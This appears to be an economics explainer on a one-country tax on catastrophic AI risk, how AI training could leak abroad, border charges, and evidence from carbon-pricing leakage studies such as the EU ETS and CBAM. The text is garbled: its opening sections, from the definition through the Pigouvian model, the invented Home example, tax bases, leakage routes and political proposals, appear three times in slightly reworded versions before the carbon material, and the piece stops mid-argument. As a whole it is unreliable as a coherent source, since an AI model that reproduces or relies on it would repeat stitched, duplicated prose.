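# Leakage and border adjustment for a one-country tax on AI risk

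## What is a tax on AI risk, and how could it leak abroad?

A tax on AI risk is meant to charge AI developers for the expected harm their systems impose on other people. The most important harms here are rare and very large, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or operators losing control of a system. As of late 2026, no country appears to levy such a tax. If one country adopted it alone (a unilateral tax), developers there would have a reason to do less of the risky work, but also a reason to move it abroad. Economists have studied the same problem with carbon taxes for decades, but the literature on AI is small and has almost no data.

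### A charge equal to the harm

The idea goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that markets go wrong when the price of an activity leaves out costs to third parties. Economists call such a cost an externality, and a tax that corrects for it a corrective or Pigouvian tax. Its rate should equal the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others.

Let x be the amount of computation a developer buys, B(x) the developer's gain from it, C(x) the developer's cost, and H(x) the expected harm to everyone else. Without a tax, the developer buys computation until the gain from one more unit equals its cost, where B′(x) = C′(x). The best amount for society is smaller because it also accounts for the harm to others, and is reached where B′(x) = C′(x) + H′(x). If the tax per unit equals H′ at that amount, a developer that considers only its own gains and costs will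 buy that amount. The tax does not forbid the activity, so a developer whose model is valuable enough will pay it and go ahead. That is the intended result if the harm is tolerable at a price, but a real worry if the harm is irreversible.

Catastrophic AI risk seems to fit the definition. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey from Carnegie Mellon University, lists it among the externalities of AI because developers collect the gains from the most capable ("frontier") models, while society at large and future generations bear a low-probability, high-impact risk. But the survey also describes the probability and the expected harm as inherently speculative, which makes it hard to set a tax whose rate should equal the expected harm.

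Suppose a developer spends 1 billion dollars in a country called Home on the computation for training one model. Home taxes that spending at 20 percent, so the developer owes 200 million dollars. One fifth of the model's sales are to customers in Home, and the rest are abroad. If harm rises in proportion to spending, 200 million dollars is the right tax when the training run carries, for example, a one in 50,000 chance of a disaster costing 10 trillion dollars. If the chance is one in 5,000, the right tax is 2 billion dollars, twice the price of the computation. If it is one in 500,000, the right tax is 20 million dollars, a rate of 2 percent. I doubt anyone can currently say which of these three probabilities is closest to the truth.

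## What is a tax on AI risk, and how could it leak abroad?

A tax on AI risk is a charge meant to make AI developers pay for the expected harm their systems cause other people. The harm that matters most here is rare and very large, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or a system that its operators can no longer control. As of late 2026, no country appears to levy such a tax. If one country adopted it alone (a unilateral tax), developers there would have reason to do less of the risky work, but also to move it abroad. Economists have studied the same problem with carbon taxes for decades, but the literature on AI is small and has almost no data.

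### A charge equal to the harm

The idea goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that markets go wrong when the price of an activity leaves out costs that fall on third parties. Economists call such a cost an externality and a tax that corrects for it a corrective, or Pigouvian, tax. The tax rate should equal the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others.

Let x be the amount of computation a developer buys, B(x) the developer's gain from it, C(x) the developer's cost, and H(x) the expected harm to everyone else. Without a tax, the developer buys computation until the gain from one more unit equals its cost, where B′(x) = C′(x). The best amount for society is smaller, where B′(x) = C′(x) + H′(x). A tax per unit equal to H′ at that second point leads the developer to choose this amount while considering only its own gains and costs. The tax doesn't forbid the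 activity, so a developer whose model is valuable enough will pay and go ahead. That is fine if the harm is tolerable at a price, but worrying if the harm is irreversible.

Catastrophic AI risk seems to fit the definition. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey from Carnegie Mellon University, lists it among the externalities of AI because developers collect the gains from the most capable ("frontier") models, while society at large and future generations bear a low-probability, high-impact risk. But the survey also describes the probability and the expected harm as inherently speculative, which is a problem for a tax whose rate should equal the expected harm.

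In a hypothetical country called Home, a developer spends 1 billion dollars on the computation for training one model. Home taxes that spending at 20 percent, so the developer owes 200 million dollars. One fifth of the model's sales go to customers in Home and the rest go abroad. If harm rises in proportion to spending, 200 million dollars is the right tax when the training run carries, for example, a one in 50,000 chance of a disaster costing 10 trillion dollars. If the chance is one in 5,000, the right tax is 2 billion dollars, twice the price of the computation. If the chance is one in 500,000, the right tax is 20 million dollars, a rate of 2 percent. Nobody can say with much confidence which of these chances is closest to the true one.

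Some economists doubt that the right policy is a tax at all, rather than a subsidy. Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), a newsletter post by Brian Albrecht, points out that computing also benefits third parties: chip makers get better at their work as they produce more, and cheap computing lets other industries invent things that the chip makers never profit from. By Pigou's logic, such spillovers call for a subsidy. Albrecht, who is sceptical of externality arguments in general, does not press the point very hard. The argument also concerns computing as a whole, whereas the catastrophic risk presumably comes from a small number of frontier training runs. A government could in principle subsidise computing in general and tax those runs.

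### What the tax could fall on

Training builds a model. A developer feeds very large amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months, and this gradually adjusts the model's weights, the long list of numbers that determines what the model does. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. The weights are a computer file, and copying it costs almost nothing compared with producing it, so a company can train a model in one country, copy the weights to a second and sell to customers in a third.

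Home has to choose a tax base, the quantity it will tax. One candidate is training compute, the computation used to build a model. Home could measure it in operations, chip-hours or, as in the invented case, money. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions the number of operations each company performs, data-centre electricity and carbon emissions as possible bases for a Pigouvian tax.

Another candidate is the token, the word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes. A token tax rises with use, but Faivre and Cen point out that it mostly misses the training that produces the models. Tokens are also hard to define. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) how anyone would identify one token when digital things can "be multiplied, divided, rearranged" without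 limit.

Revenue is easier to define, except when a company runs its AI service in its own data centre and has no rental income to declare. It is also a poor measure of danger, because a company would pay more tax on a popular, harmless product than on a dangerous one that loses money.

The tax base closest to the harm is assessed risk. A regulator would test each model and tax it according to the result. Faivre and Cen discuss a mild version, in which firms owe less if their systems do well on published safety tests. They worry that firms would learn to pass the tests without making their systems much safer.

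Compute can be measured before the model exists, which makes it attractive to tax, but it is only a proxy for risk. A weather model and a model that can plan cyberattacks might use the same amount of computation and would then owe the same tax. Training methods also improve, so the same dangerous ability needs less computation each year and is taxed less, though it remains just as dangerous. If Home taxes only training runs above some size, developers can restructure them to stay just below it; Faivre and Cen call such thresholds "brittle". The statute must also define which computation is taxable. Economic Forces asks whether a chip rendering a video game would count, and predicts that any definition will be either narrow enough to dodge or broad enough to tax everything with a processor.

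There is still a decent argument for taxing early in the chain. Faivre and Cen hold that a tax should be levied close to production when the harm arises there and is hard to reverse, and one of their examples is a frontier model that anyone can use without safeguards. Unfortunately, this would mean taxing the training run, which a developer can carry out in another country.

### How activity leaks

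Activity leakage, written L, is the rise in AI activity abroad that a tax causes, divided by the fall in AI activity at home that it causes:

L = (rise abroad) ÷ (fall at home)

If a tax cuts training in Home by $1 billion and raises training elsewhere by $300 million, L is 0.3 and the world total falls by $700 million. In general, the world total falls by (1 − L) times the fall at home. When L is 1, the tax only moves training abroad, and when L is above 1, the tax raises the world total.

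L includes only the foreign growth that the tax *causes*. AI data centres are going up in many countries for reasons unrelated to any tax, and counting all of that growth would greatly exaggerate L. L also measures activity rather than danger. A dollar of training abroad may carry more or less expected harm than a dollar of training at home, so the leakage of risk can differ a good deal from L.

Leakage can run by three routes, and the invented case has room for all of them.

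The obvious form of leakage is existing work moving abroad. The developer rents a data centre in an untaxed country, trains the same model there and copies the weights back. This saves 200 million dollars in tax, so on cost alone the move is worthwhile if training abroad costs less than 200 million extra. If the developer moves, the whole billion dollars of spending shifts from Home to the other country, and L is 1 for that training run.

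Alternatively, the developer stays and foreign rivals gain customers. A foreign competitor with otherwise identical costs has a 200 million dollar cost advantage. It can undercut the developer both in Home and in the rest of the world, where the developer makes four fifths of its sales. As the rival wins business, it has more money and more reason to train its own models.

The last route is through the price of AI chips. Developers in Home respond to the tax by buying fewer chips. Manufacturers sell chips on a nearly global market, so the weaker demand lowers the price and developers elsewhere buy more. This can happen without any developer moving or any customer changing supplier, so a government watching only for departing companies would miss it.

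The usual proposal against leakage is a border charge (also called border adjustment), a charge on foreign AI services sold in the taxing country, set to match the domestic tax. It would apply to the rival's sales in Home, and to the developer's own sales there if the developer had moved its training abroad. This removes the advantage of being foreign only in the Home market, because the charge does not apply to the other four fifths of sales. It also does not directly affect what a foreign developer pays for chips.

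### Where the proposals stand

Most of the AI taxes that politicians and economists discussed in 2026 have a different purpose from the one described above. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, analyse what such taxes would do to public revenue if AI displaced most human labour. In their model, a compute tax works as a tax on capital. It discourages investment in data centres, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly reserve it for a later stage, when AI systems produce most of the economy's output and use much of it themselves. They prefer a token tax on final consumers in the earlier stage, while people still do the consuming, because it works as a tax on consumption.

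A footnote in Korinek and Lockwood's paper sets aside taxes that correct externalities, including existential risk, so their objection to compute taxes may not apply to a tax on AI risk. The objection rests on a classic result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, that a government raising revenue should not tax the inputs to production, because doing so makes firms produce less efficiently. A corrective tax on compute, by contrast, is meant to change how firms produce. Korinek and Lockwood also include taxing negative externalities among the standard lessons of their field.

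US Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an excise tax on the energy that data centres use. NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* dates the plan to May 2026 and describes it as giving few specifics. Jacobs's *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* reports that her reasons were household electricity bills and a fairer division of AI's gains.

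## What is a tax on AI risk, and how could it leak abroad?

A tax on AI risk is a charge meant to make AI developers pay for the expected harm their systems impose on other people. The most important harms here are rare and very large, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or operators losing control of a system. As of late 2026, no country appears to levy such a tax. If one country adopted it alone (a unilateral tax), developers there would have a reason both to reduce their risky work and to move it abroad. Economists have studied the same problem with carbon taxes for decades, but the literature on AI is small and has almost no data.

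### A charge equal to the harm

The idea goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that markets go wrong when the price of an activity leaves out costs that fall on third parties. Economists call such a cost an externality and a tax that corrects for it a corrective or Pigouvian tax. The tax rate should equal the harm one more unit of the activity does to others.

Let x be the amount of computation a developer buys, B(x) the developer's gain from it, C(x) the developer's cost, and H(x) the expected harm to everyone else. Without a tax, the developer keeps buying until the gain from one more unit equals its cost, where B′(x) = C′(x). Society would want it to stop earlier, where B′(x) = C′(x) + H′(x). A tax per unit equal to H′ at that second point makes it in the developer's own interest to stop there. The tax does not forbid the activity, so a developer whose model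 is valuable enough pays and goes ahead. This is fine if the harm is tolerable at a price, but a real worry if the harm is irreversible.

Catastrophic AI risk seems to fit the definition. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey from Carnegie Mellon University, lists it among the externalities of AI because developers collect the gains from the most capable ("frontier") models, while society at large and future generations bear a low-probability, high-impact risk. But the survey also describes the probability and the expected harm as inherently speculative, which is a problem for a tax whose rate should equal the expected harm.

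In an invented example, a developer spends 1 billion dollars on the computation for training one model in a country called Home. Home taxes that spending at 20 percent, so the developer owes 200 million dollars. One fifth of the model's sales are to customers in Home and the rest are abroad. If harm rises in step with spending, 200 million dollars is the right tax when the training run carries, for example, a one in 50,000 chance of a disaster costing 10 trillion dollars. If the chance is one in 5,000, the right tax is 2 billion dollars, twice the cost of the computation. If it is one in 500,000, the right tax is 20 million dollars, a rate of 2 percent. Nobody can say with much confidence which of these estimates is closest.

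Some economists doubt whether computing should be taxed rather than subsidised. In the newsletter post *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026), Brian Albrecht points to benefits that also spill over to third parties. Chip makers get better at their work as they produce more, and cheap computing lets other industries invent things that the chip makers never profit from. By Pigou's logic, such spillovers call for a subsidy. Albrecht, who is sceptical of externality arguments in general, does not press the point very hard. His point also concerns computing as a whole, whereas the catastrophic risk presumably comes from a small number of frontier training runs. A government could in principle tax those runs while subsidising computing in general.

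### What the tax could fall on

Training builds a model. A developer feeds very large amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months, gradually adjusting the model's weights, the long list of numbers that determines what the model does. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. The weights are a computer file that costs almost nothing to copy compared with producing it, so a company can train in one country, copy the weights to a second and sell to customers in a third.

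Home has to choose a tax base, the quantity it will tax. One option is training compute, the computation that goes into building a model. Home could measure it in operations, chip-hours or, as in the invented case, money. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions the number of operations each company uses as a possible base for a Pigouvian tax, along with data-centre electricity and carbon emissions.

Another candidate is the token, the word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes. A token tax rises with use but, as Faivre and Cen point out, mostly misses the training that produces the models. Tokens are also hard to define. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked how anyone would identify one token when digital things can multiply, divide and rearrange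 without limit.

Revenue is easier to define, except when a company runs its AI service in its own data centre and so has no rental income to declare. But it is a poor measure of danger, because a company would pay more tax on a popular, harmless product than on a dangerous one that hardly sells.

The tax base closest to the harm is assessed risk. A regulator would test each model and tax it according to the result. Faivre and Cen discuss a mild version, in which firms owe less if their systems do well on published safety tests. They worry that firms would pass the tests while changing little about the systems themselves.

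Compute can be measured before a model exists, but it is only a proxy for risk. A weather model and a model that can plan cyberattacks might use the same amount of computation and would then owe the same tax. Training methods also improve, so a model with the same dangerous ability may need less computation each year and owe less tax. If Home taxes only training runs above some size, developers can restructure them to stay just below it; Faivre and Cen call such thresholds "brittle". The statute must also define which computation is taxable. Economic Forces raises the case of a chip rendering a video game, and predicts that any definition will be either narrow enough to dodge or broad enough to tax everything with a processor.

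There is still a decent argument for taxing early in the chain. Faivre and Cen argue that when harm arises in production and is hard to reverse, the tax should be levied close to production. Their example is the unrestricted availability of frontier models without guardrails. But that means taxing the training run, which a developer may be able to carry out in another country.

### How activity leaks

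Activity leakage, written L, is the rise in AI activity abroad that a tax causes, divided by the fall in AI activity at home that it causes:

L = (rise abroad) ÷ (fall at home)

If a tax cuts training in Home by 1 billion dollars and raises training elsewhere by 300 million, L is 0.3, or 30 percent, and the world total falls by 700 million. In general, the world total falls by (1 − L) times the fall in Home. When L is 1, the tax only moves training abroad, and when L is above 1, it raises the world total.

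L includes only the foreign growth that the tax *causes*. AI data centres are going up in many countries for reasons unrelated to any tax, and counting all of that growth would greatly overstate L. L also measures activity rather than danger. A dollar of training abroad may carry more or less expected harm than a dollar of training at home, so the leakage of risk can differ a good deal from L.

Leakage can run by three routes, and the invented case has room for all of them.

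The obvious kind of leakage is existing work moving abroad. The developer rents a data centre in an untaxed country, trains the same model there and copies the weights back. This saves 200 million dollars in tax, so on cost alone the move is worthwhile if training abroad costs less than 200 million dollars extra. If the developer moves, the whole billion dollars of spending shifts from Home to the other country, so L is about 1 for that training run.

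Alternatively, the developer stays and foreign rivals gain customers. A foreign competitor with otherwise identical costs has a 200 million dollar cost advantage. It can undercut the developer in Home and in the rest of the world, where the developer makes four fifths of its sales. As the rival wins business, it has more money and more reason to train its own models.

The last route is through the price of AI chips. Developers in Home respond to the tax by buying fewer chips. If manufacturers sell those chips on something like a world market, the weaker demand lowers the price, and developers elsewhere buy more. This can happen without any company moving or any customer changing supplier, so a government watching only for departing companies would miss it.

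The usual proposal against leakage is a border charge (also called border adjustment) on foreign AI services sold in the taxing country, set to match the domestic tax. It would apply to the rival's sales to customers in Home, and to the developer's own sales there if the developer had moved its training abroad. This would remove the advantage of being foreign in the Home market, but not in the other markets, which make up four fifths of sales. It also wouldn't directly change the price that foreign developers pay for chips.

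### Where the proposals stand

Most of the AI taxes that politicians and economists discussed in 2026 are meant for something other than reducing catastrophic risk. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, examine how such taxes would affect public revenue if AI displaced most human labour. In their model, a compute tax works as a tax on capital and discourages investment in data centres. They would therefore mostly reserve it for a later stage, when AI systems produce most of the economy's output and use a growing share of it themselves. In the earlier stage, while people still do the consuming, they prefer a token tax on final consumers, which works as a tax on consumption.

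In a footnote to their paper, Korinek and Lockwood set aside taxes meant to address externalities, including existential risk, which limits how widely their conclusions apply. The objection to compute taxes rests on Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees's classic result that a government raising revenue should not tax the inputs to production, because doing so makes firms produce less efficiently. But a corrective tax on compute is meant to change how firms produce. Korinek and Lockwood themselves include taxing negative externalities among the standard lessons of their field.

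US Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an excise tax on the energy that data centres use. NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* dates the plan to May 2026 and says it gave few specifics. Jacobs's *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* gives Warren's reasons as household electricity bills and a fairer division of AI's gains.

Senator Ron Wyden's plan is more detailed. Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), a white paper from August, outlines a tax at a low single-digit rate on the gross receipts of data centres in the United States, with the money going to affected workers and communities. The staff proposed a rule for data centres in space but left open how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers. By November Wyden had released draft legislation, and Akin's *Why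 New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) names Senators Schumer, Bennet and Warren as joining him. The draft still has no rate, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), which also reports a rival proposal from Senator Ruben Gallego for a 10 percent tax on data-centre revenue.

Other bills differ more in their tax base than in their purpose. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes two of them. Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax tokens at a rate linked to unemployment and spend the proceeds on job programmes, and Representative Andrea Salinas's would charge large data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a 50 percent tax, payable in shares, to fund payments to every American. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) puts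 the threshold for that tax at 200 million dollars of annual gross receipts. Faivre and Cen do address catastrophic risk, but even they suggest taxing the excess profits of large developers, and they concede that such a tax does not price the particular harm at the margin.

Gordon and Patel note in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that a tax that sharply reduces AI use destroys its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI down. A sharp fall in AI use is a failure if the tax is meant to raise revenue, but it might be the right result if the tax is meant to reduce risk, provided the activity has stopped and not moved to another country.

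Critics say a one-country tax would move AI development abroad. Economic Forces argues that a unilateral American compute tax "pushes training runs to Canada, the Gulf states", or wherever else power is cheap and taxes are lower. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, goes further and claims that the tax would only redirect investment, without hindering AI development worldwide. Faivre and Cen, who favour AI taxes, also warn that without coordination between governments, mobile firms "may simply shift where they train and run models".

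These claims differ in strength. The Economic Forces argument requires only an L above zero, which hardly anyone would dispute. ITIF's version implies an L close to 1. Its evidence is that AI firms have begun looking at sites in Brazil and Mexico as state and federal policymakers in the United States resist new data centres. That shows some willingness to build abroad, but not how much would move in response to a tax, or how much of it would be frontier training. Wyden's staff suggest instead that America's lead in advanced data centres, along with barriers unrelated to tax, may prevent some of the avoidance. Neither they nor the critics estimate L. Carbon pricing is the nearest policy for which economists have tried to measure it.

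## How much leakage did carbon pricing cause?

Carbon pricing seems to have caused less leakage than its opponents feared, but most of the measurements come from years when carbon prices were low. In economic models, leakage is usually between 5 and 25 percent. Studies of the early years of Europe's carbon market mostly found none, but some newer studies have found leakage.

A carbon price is a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide that a firm emits. A government can set the price directly as a tax, or issue a limited number of emission permits and let firms trade them. The European Union chose permits, and its Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) has run since 2005.

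### The routes

The carbon literature usually treats a factory that moves abroad and a foreign rival that takes its customers as one route, lost competitiveness.

The second route is cheaper fossil fuel, which works like cheaper AI chips. When a group of countries burns less coal, oil and gas, world prices fall and other countries burn more. A 2003 study by Kuik and Gerlagh, summarised in the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), put leakage from a Kyoto-style agreement at 11 percent and found that lower energy prices were the main cause. Over decades this route could matter more, because fuel that Europe leaves in the ground is still there for someone else to burn later. Habermacher (2015), in *Carbon Leakage*, notes that this reasoning suggests leakage rates approaching 100 percent. The argument is weaker if clean energy eventually becomes so cheap that nobody wants the remaining fuel.

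Cleaner technology can reduce leakage. A carbon price gives firms a reason to develop production methods that emit less, and foreign firms may copy those methods if they also save money. Emissions abroad then fall too, and L could in principle be negative. This route is the hardest to measure because the emissions cuts may come years later in a country with no carbon price.

### What the models predict

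Most of the predictions come from computable general equilibrium models, which simulate the world economy and let prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market. Researchers run a model with and without a carbon price and compare emissions abroad.

*The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012) compares results from several models, because different teams make different assumptions. In this Energy Modeling Forum project, every team used the same base data and simulated a coalition of developed countries acting alone to cut world emissions by 10 percent. Estimated leakage ranged from 5 to 19 percent, with a mean of 12 percent.

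The teams then added a border adjustment, which taxed the carbon in imports and refunded the carbon price on exports. Mean leakage fell to 8 percent, with a range of 2 to 12. The adjustment had a larger effect on heavy industry, where output in the coalition's energy-intensive, trade-exposed sectors fell by 1 percent instead of 2.8 percent. It also shifted much of the cost abroad, reducing the coalition's GDP loss from three times that of the other countries to about the same as theirs.

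*Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) collects 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. Leakage typically ranged from 5 to 25 percent without border adjustment (mean 14) and from −5 to 15 percent with it (mean 6). No estimate without border adjustment was negative, so if the technology route operates in these models at all, it never outweighs the other two.

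Branger and Quirion also estimated how much each assumption matters. All else equal, border adjustment lowers leakage by about 6 percentage points. Enlarging the coalition from Europe alone to most industrialised countries plus China, which raises its share of world emissions from 15 to 71 percent, lowers leakage by about 7 points. Their analysis leaves about half of the variation between estimates unexplained, and they warn against putting too much confidence in the results.

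The fuel route probably explains why border adjustment doesn't remove all the leakage. A charge on imported steel doesn't stop a power station in another country from burning more coal when coal becomes cheaper. General equilibrium models include this route, and most of them still show some leakage after the adjustment. Most single-industry models leave it out, and in those the adjustment removes the leakage.

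A few models give much higher numbers. In a 2005 model by Babiker, which made different assumptions about production, leakage reached 130 percent, so the policy raised world emissions. Few economists consider that likely, but it shows that the usual estimate of 5 to 25 percent depends on how modellers assume heavy industry works.

### What economists measured afterwards

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 is a natural place to look for leakage because it set binding emission targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Union but none for China or India. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) estimated the carbon emitted in producing goods traded among 40 countries in 12 industries from 1995 to 2007. Countries with targets imported about 8 percent more carbon from countries without them than they otherwise would have, and those imports were about 3 percent more carbon-intensive.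 The evidence of leakage was robust in at least five of the 12 industries, including basic metals and paper, while textiles and wood seemed unaffected.

The 8 percent measures the rise in imported carbon relative to earlier imports, whereas a leakage rate measures it relative to the fall in emissions at home. Suppose a country emits 100 tonnes and its imports from countries without targets contain another 20. An 8 percent rise in imported carbon is 1.6 tonnes. If emissions at home fall by 7 tonnes, L is 1.6 divided by 7, or about 0.23. The 20 tonnes is a made-up figure, and L would be higher for a country that imports more carbon.

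A second paper by the same economists found much more leakage. *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) found that Kyoto targets cut domestic emissions by about 7 percent but did not lower countries' carbon footprints, which include the carbon in imports. That implies an L of around 1. To separate the effect of Kyoto from the reasons countries joined it, the economists used membership of the International Criminal Court as a stand-in for Kyoto commitments. Countries willing to join one treaty are more likely to join another, and joining a court shouldn't change emissions directly. But the court's members may have been moving away from heavy industry anyway, at a time when Chinese exports were growing very fast, in which case the method would wrongly attribute some of that shift to Kyoto. The result deserves some weight, but probably less than the many lower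 estimates.

Early studies of the EU ETS were more reassuring. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, compared trade flows across industries with different carbon costs and found no evidence of leakage. They used four measures of how strict the policy was and examined both net trade and trade between pairs of countries. Some industries faced more than trivial carbon costs, so low costs alone don't explain the result. An earlier version of the paper, *Has the European Emissions Trading System Induced Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, put the cost of embedded carbon at between 0.1 and 50 percent of the product's price.

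Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, compared French manufacturers in the EU's emissions trading scheme with similar ones outside it. The regulated firms cut emissions by 14 to 16 percent, with no detectable loss of output and no sign that they had outsourced polluting production to unregulated firms or markets. They had invested in equipment that used less energy. Such equipment lowers running costs once it is paid for, which may be why the carbon price did the firms so little damage.

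The newest firm-level study, *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes* (Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean, 2025), found leakage among the customers of regulated industries, such as a French machine maker that buys steel, which earlier studies hadn't examined. It compared French manufacturers' imports of regulated and unregulated inputs before and after the ETS began. By 2019 the share of regulated inputs that the average firm imported from outside the EU had risen from 29.7 to 34 percent. Some of the increase came from firms finding non-European suppliers for the first time. The effect became statistically significant only from 2013, after the period that most earlier studies covered.

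The 4.3 point rise is good evidence that some purchases moved, but it isn't a leakage rate either. Coster and colleagues track one country's buyers and say their analysis can't show what happened to global emissions. In their simulation of a 100 euro carbon tax, the emissions in French firms' inputs fall by only 0.42 percent because some purchases shift abroad. Adding an equal charge on imports increases the reduction to 3.07 percent and reverses the leakage, but it also raises prices in France.

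Other recent work also points to higher leakage. Böning and colleagues (2023), whose findings appear in World Commerce Review's *The EU must stop carbon leakage at the border*, conclude that the ETS cut emissions but caused leakage in regulated industries. Because high carbon prices are rare, Misch and Wingender (2021) at the International Monetary Fund studied changes in energy prices instead, which affect energy-intensive factories in much the same way. They found that leakage differs between countries and could be larger than existing estimates.

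### Why the measured effects are often small

The simplest explanation is that permits were cheap. Coster and colleagues point out that the ETS hardly constrained anyone before the 2010s. A study that ends in 2011 therefore mostly tests a weak policy, while the Energy Modeling Forum simulated a far stronger one, a 10% cut in world emissions.

Firms also got many of their permits free. According to Clean Energy Wire, the EU gives a larger share of free permits to the industries it thinks are most likely to leave. A steelmaker with enough free permits had little extra cost to escape by moving, and it could lose the permits if it closed its plant. The early studies therefore measured leakage under carbon pricing that already protected firms, and they are much weaker evidence of how much leakage a tax without that protection would cause.

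Relocation is expensive too. A blast furnace costs a great deal and lasts for decades, so an owner may keep it running through years of moderate carbon prices. Any leakage would then appear slowly, as companies build new furnaces elsewhere. In the simulation by Coster and colleagues, only the largest quarter of firms shifted purchases abroad, presumably because finding and managing a foreign supplier has fixed costs that small firms can't cover.

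Finally, the measured and modelled estimates often cover different kinds of leakage. Trade data can show steel moving from one country to another, but a study that compares European industries or firms cannot detect a power station in Asia burning more coal because the world price fell. The models include both effects. A finding of no leakage through trade is therefore compatible with total leakage of about 10 percent, if most of it comes through fuel prices.

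### The border charge since January 2026

The EU is phasing out the free permits and replacing them with the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), a charge on the carbon in certain imports. Importers had to report emissions from October 2023, and the charge has applied to imports since January 2026. Iron and steel made up 98 percent of the tonnage covered by CBAM in the first week of January 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Tougher EU customs checks as carbon border rules enforce 50-tonne limits* (2026).

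EU steel imports fell to between 7 and 7.2 million tonnes in the first quarter, from 8.2 million a year earlier, according to a Ukrainian news report, Obozrevatel's *Экомито CBAM ударило по импорту и экспорту стали* (2026). But the EU had tightened its steel quotas at the same time and demand was weak, so we can't attribute the whole fall to the charge.

For importers with verified emissions data, the charge was also tiny. On a tonne of steel whose production emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, an importer would owe about 151 euros at the first-quarter price, but the phase-in reduced that to 3.77 euros. Importers without such data had to use the EU's much higher default values, and Obozrevatel reports that some could owe up to 590 euros. Early changes in trade may therefore reflect missing paperwork more than carbon emissions. The phase-in matches the withdrawal of free permits, which S&P Global's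 *Europe's steel industry faces its 2026 reckoning with CBAM* (2026) puts at 2.5 percent in 2026, nearly 50 percent by 2030 and 100 percent in 2034.

Some firms reacted before any charge was due. In *Even the Announcement Matters?*, Aytun, Berg and colleagues found that the Turkish manufacturers most exposed to the planned charge exported relatively less of the covered products after it was announced. In data for 2019 to 2023, Aytun and colleagues also found that these firms sold more outside the EU and invested more in machinery. The new machinery could be an example of the technology route, if it is cleaner. The diverted exports are less encouraging, because producing a tonne of steel does the same climate damage whether the buyer is in Germany or Egypt.

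*Carbon at the Gate* (2025), a student thesis, estimates that the reporting rules alone cut covered imports by 34.4 percent. That is hard to believe for a paperwork requirement. Dolphin (2026), in a European Central Bank working paper, estimates that even the charge itself adds only 0.1 percent to the value of EU imports on average. That average includes goods the charge doesn't cover, so the effect on steel is larger, but the estimate that covered imports fell by a third still needs better evidence.

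The charge may also reduce leakage by persuading other countries to price carbon themselves, and Bruegel's *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026) reports early signs of this. Silva's *EU industrial emissions fall as Commission outlines proposed CBAM extension* (2026) reports that industrial emissions under the ETS fell by 3.3 percent in 2025. That figure doesn't show how much leakage occurred, because domestic emissions fall both when a factory gets cleaner and when it loses customers to a foreign competitor.

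### Would AI leak more than steel or cement?

A one-country tax on AI risk would probably cause more leakage than carbon pricing did, mainly because AI products cost almost nothing to ship. But some features of the industry would tend to reduce leakage, and the comparison relies on analogy because nobody has measured how AI developers respond to such a tax.

Leakage should depend on the taxed cost's share of total cost. At the first-quarter price, the full carbon charge on that steel is about a fifth of its market price of 750 to 800 euros. In the example of Home, the tax is 20 percent of spending on training computation, so if computation is half of the developer's total costs, the tax adds 10 percent to them. AI should then leak less than steel that gets no free permits. At the 200 percent rate that goes with a one in 5,000 chance of disaster, the tax would double the developer's costs,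 and AI should leak more than either steel or cement. At a 2 percent rate, the tax would add 1 percent to total costs, and hardly any developers would move.

AI's lower trade costs should make it leak more than steel and especially cement. Cement is heavy and cheap, so hauling it a long way can cost more than avoiding the carbon price saves. Steel is easier to transport but still needs ships and ports. A finished AI model crosses a border as a file, and its answers cross as text. Aichele and Felbermayr note that shifting production to escape regulation matters most when trade costs are low. Consistent with this, Branger and Quirion find that leakage is about 3.4 points higher in economic models where buyers switch easily between domestic and foreign goods than in models where they don't. That estimate is for physical goods, so it may understate the effect for AI. Some customers will still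 insist on a domestic supplier for legal or security reasons, which reduces leakage a little.

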